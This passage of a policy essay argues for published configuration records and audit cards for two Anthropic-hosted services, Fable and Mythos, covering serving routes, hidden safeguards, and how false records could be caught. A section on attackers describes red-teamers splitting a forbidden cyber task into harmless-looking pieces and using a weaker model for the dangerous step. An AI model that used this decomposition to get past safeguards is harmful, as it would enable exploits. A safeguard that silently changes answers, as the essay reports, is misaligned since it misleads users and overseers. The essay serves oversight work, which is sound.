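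Anthropic disclosed the June safeguard in its system card on launch day, so it arguably wouldn't have broken a pledge against undisclosed interventions. It would still have failed the requirement for prominent disclosure, because Forethought specifically rules out disclosure in an obscure section of a model card. The pledge also covers only interventions that depend on a condition, so a developer could add a steering vector to every Fable request and no Mythos requests without breaking it. The second field of the record would cover both cases.

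Forethought also proposes a "system spec" describing how a whole deployment should behave, including everything around the model. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should help as well as it can, or else "make any ways in which it is failing to do so clear". Forethought argues that the June safeguard plausibly broke this rule, even though Anthropic had trained the model to follow it. A system spec would apply the same rule to the deployed service. A checker would still need a record of what Anthropic is running to see whether the service complies.

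*IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) gives evaluators a protocol for testing business AI systems. The protocol identifies a system by its model, serving route (the provider and path through which requests reach the model), numerical precision, effort level, input and output limits, tools, required output format and test software. It treats two systems that differ only in serving route as different systems, and a score for one does not transfer to the other.

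In one evaluation, the same weights scored 26.12 at one hosting company and 62.25 at another on the same 128 tasks. The first host turned out to accept at most four images per request, although some tasks needed 13. The second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens while advertising a limit of 262,144. Each score comes from a single run, so these limits may not explain the whole gap.

A configuration record should include the serving route and the limits from this list, because customers can reach Fable through four companies' platforms. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also have an optional fast mode, which Anthropic says generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. The record should state whether fast mode uses the same weight files at the same precision. Only the developer can supply such details. Stenstrom and colleagues point out that an outside evaluator of a closed model never controls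 the route, the precision and the limits all at once. But their list has no field for system prompts, adapters or classifiers, so it would not have revealed the June safeguard.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the context of an audit, to be read alongside system cards and similar documents. For Fable and Mythos, an audit card could list which configuration the auditor tested, on what dates, with what access, and whether Anthropic could redact the findings. It would have made clear that some outside groups tested Mythos and others tested Fable. A reader needs both the configuration record, which describes the two services, and an audit card, which describes how someone checked them.

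### Whether a detailed record helps attackers

The main objection to publishing all this is that a precise description of a safeguard helps people get round it. Some of Anthropic's evidence supports this. Trajectory Labs, a company hired to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Anthropic found that in ten of the sessions the company reported, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying the dangerous step. Someone who knows exactly what the safeguards block can split up a task more efficiently.

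But the testers managed this without a confidential record, and much of the boundary is already public. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. In one internal test, Anthropic also tells an automated attacker about every block and lets it go back and try something else, for up to 400 calls, so it evidently expects attackers to learn from being blocked. Publishing each safeguard's area, action and notice would therefore tell attackers little they couldn't find out with an ordinary account. Thresholds and training examples would help them considerably more, but the developer can show those only to an auditor.

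Under that solution, the public would have to take an auditor's word for any field that Anthropic kept private. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own work. They tested a third hosting company but kept its name in a signed private receipt because the company's terms prohibit benchmarking. They concede that this leaves the system under-identified by their own definition, and that no outsider could reproduce the result even in principle.

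The developer can reduce this drawback by publishing a commitment to each private field. Outsiders could then see that a threshold exists and when it changed, and an auditor could confirm that the live service uses the committed value. For an urgent fix, the developer could publish the date immediately and the description a few weeks later. Even if it withholds other entries, the developer should always publicly list the existence of any component that changes answers without telling the user, because outsiders are least likely to discover such a component themselves.

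### Why a published record can still be false

A detailed record gives people more chances to catch a false statement. Suppose someone thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that an entry in the record is true. If outside tests would expose a false entry 80% of the time and never contradict a true one, passing them raises the odds to 9 / (1 − 0.8), or 45 to 1. If outsiders can't test the entry, the odds stay at 9 to 1 no matter how long it goes unchallenged.

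Anyone can test the entry for the fallback model by sending Fable a question that triggers a classifier and checking which model answers. But Anthropic could publish the same weight hash for Fable and Mythos without customers noticing, regardless of which weights its servers load.

Such an entry is still worth having because it gives insiders something definite to contradict. If Mythos ran with an adapter, an engineer who knew this could disprove "adapters: none" with a single configuration file, but couldn't easily disprove "the same underlying model", which is loose enough to allow an adapter. An auditor given access a year later could also compare the dated entry with Anthropic's internal records from that day.

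A developer can publish a false record by accident too, for instance by hashing a file that some of its servers don't load. Every entry would look correct until somebody compared the record with the running service.
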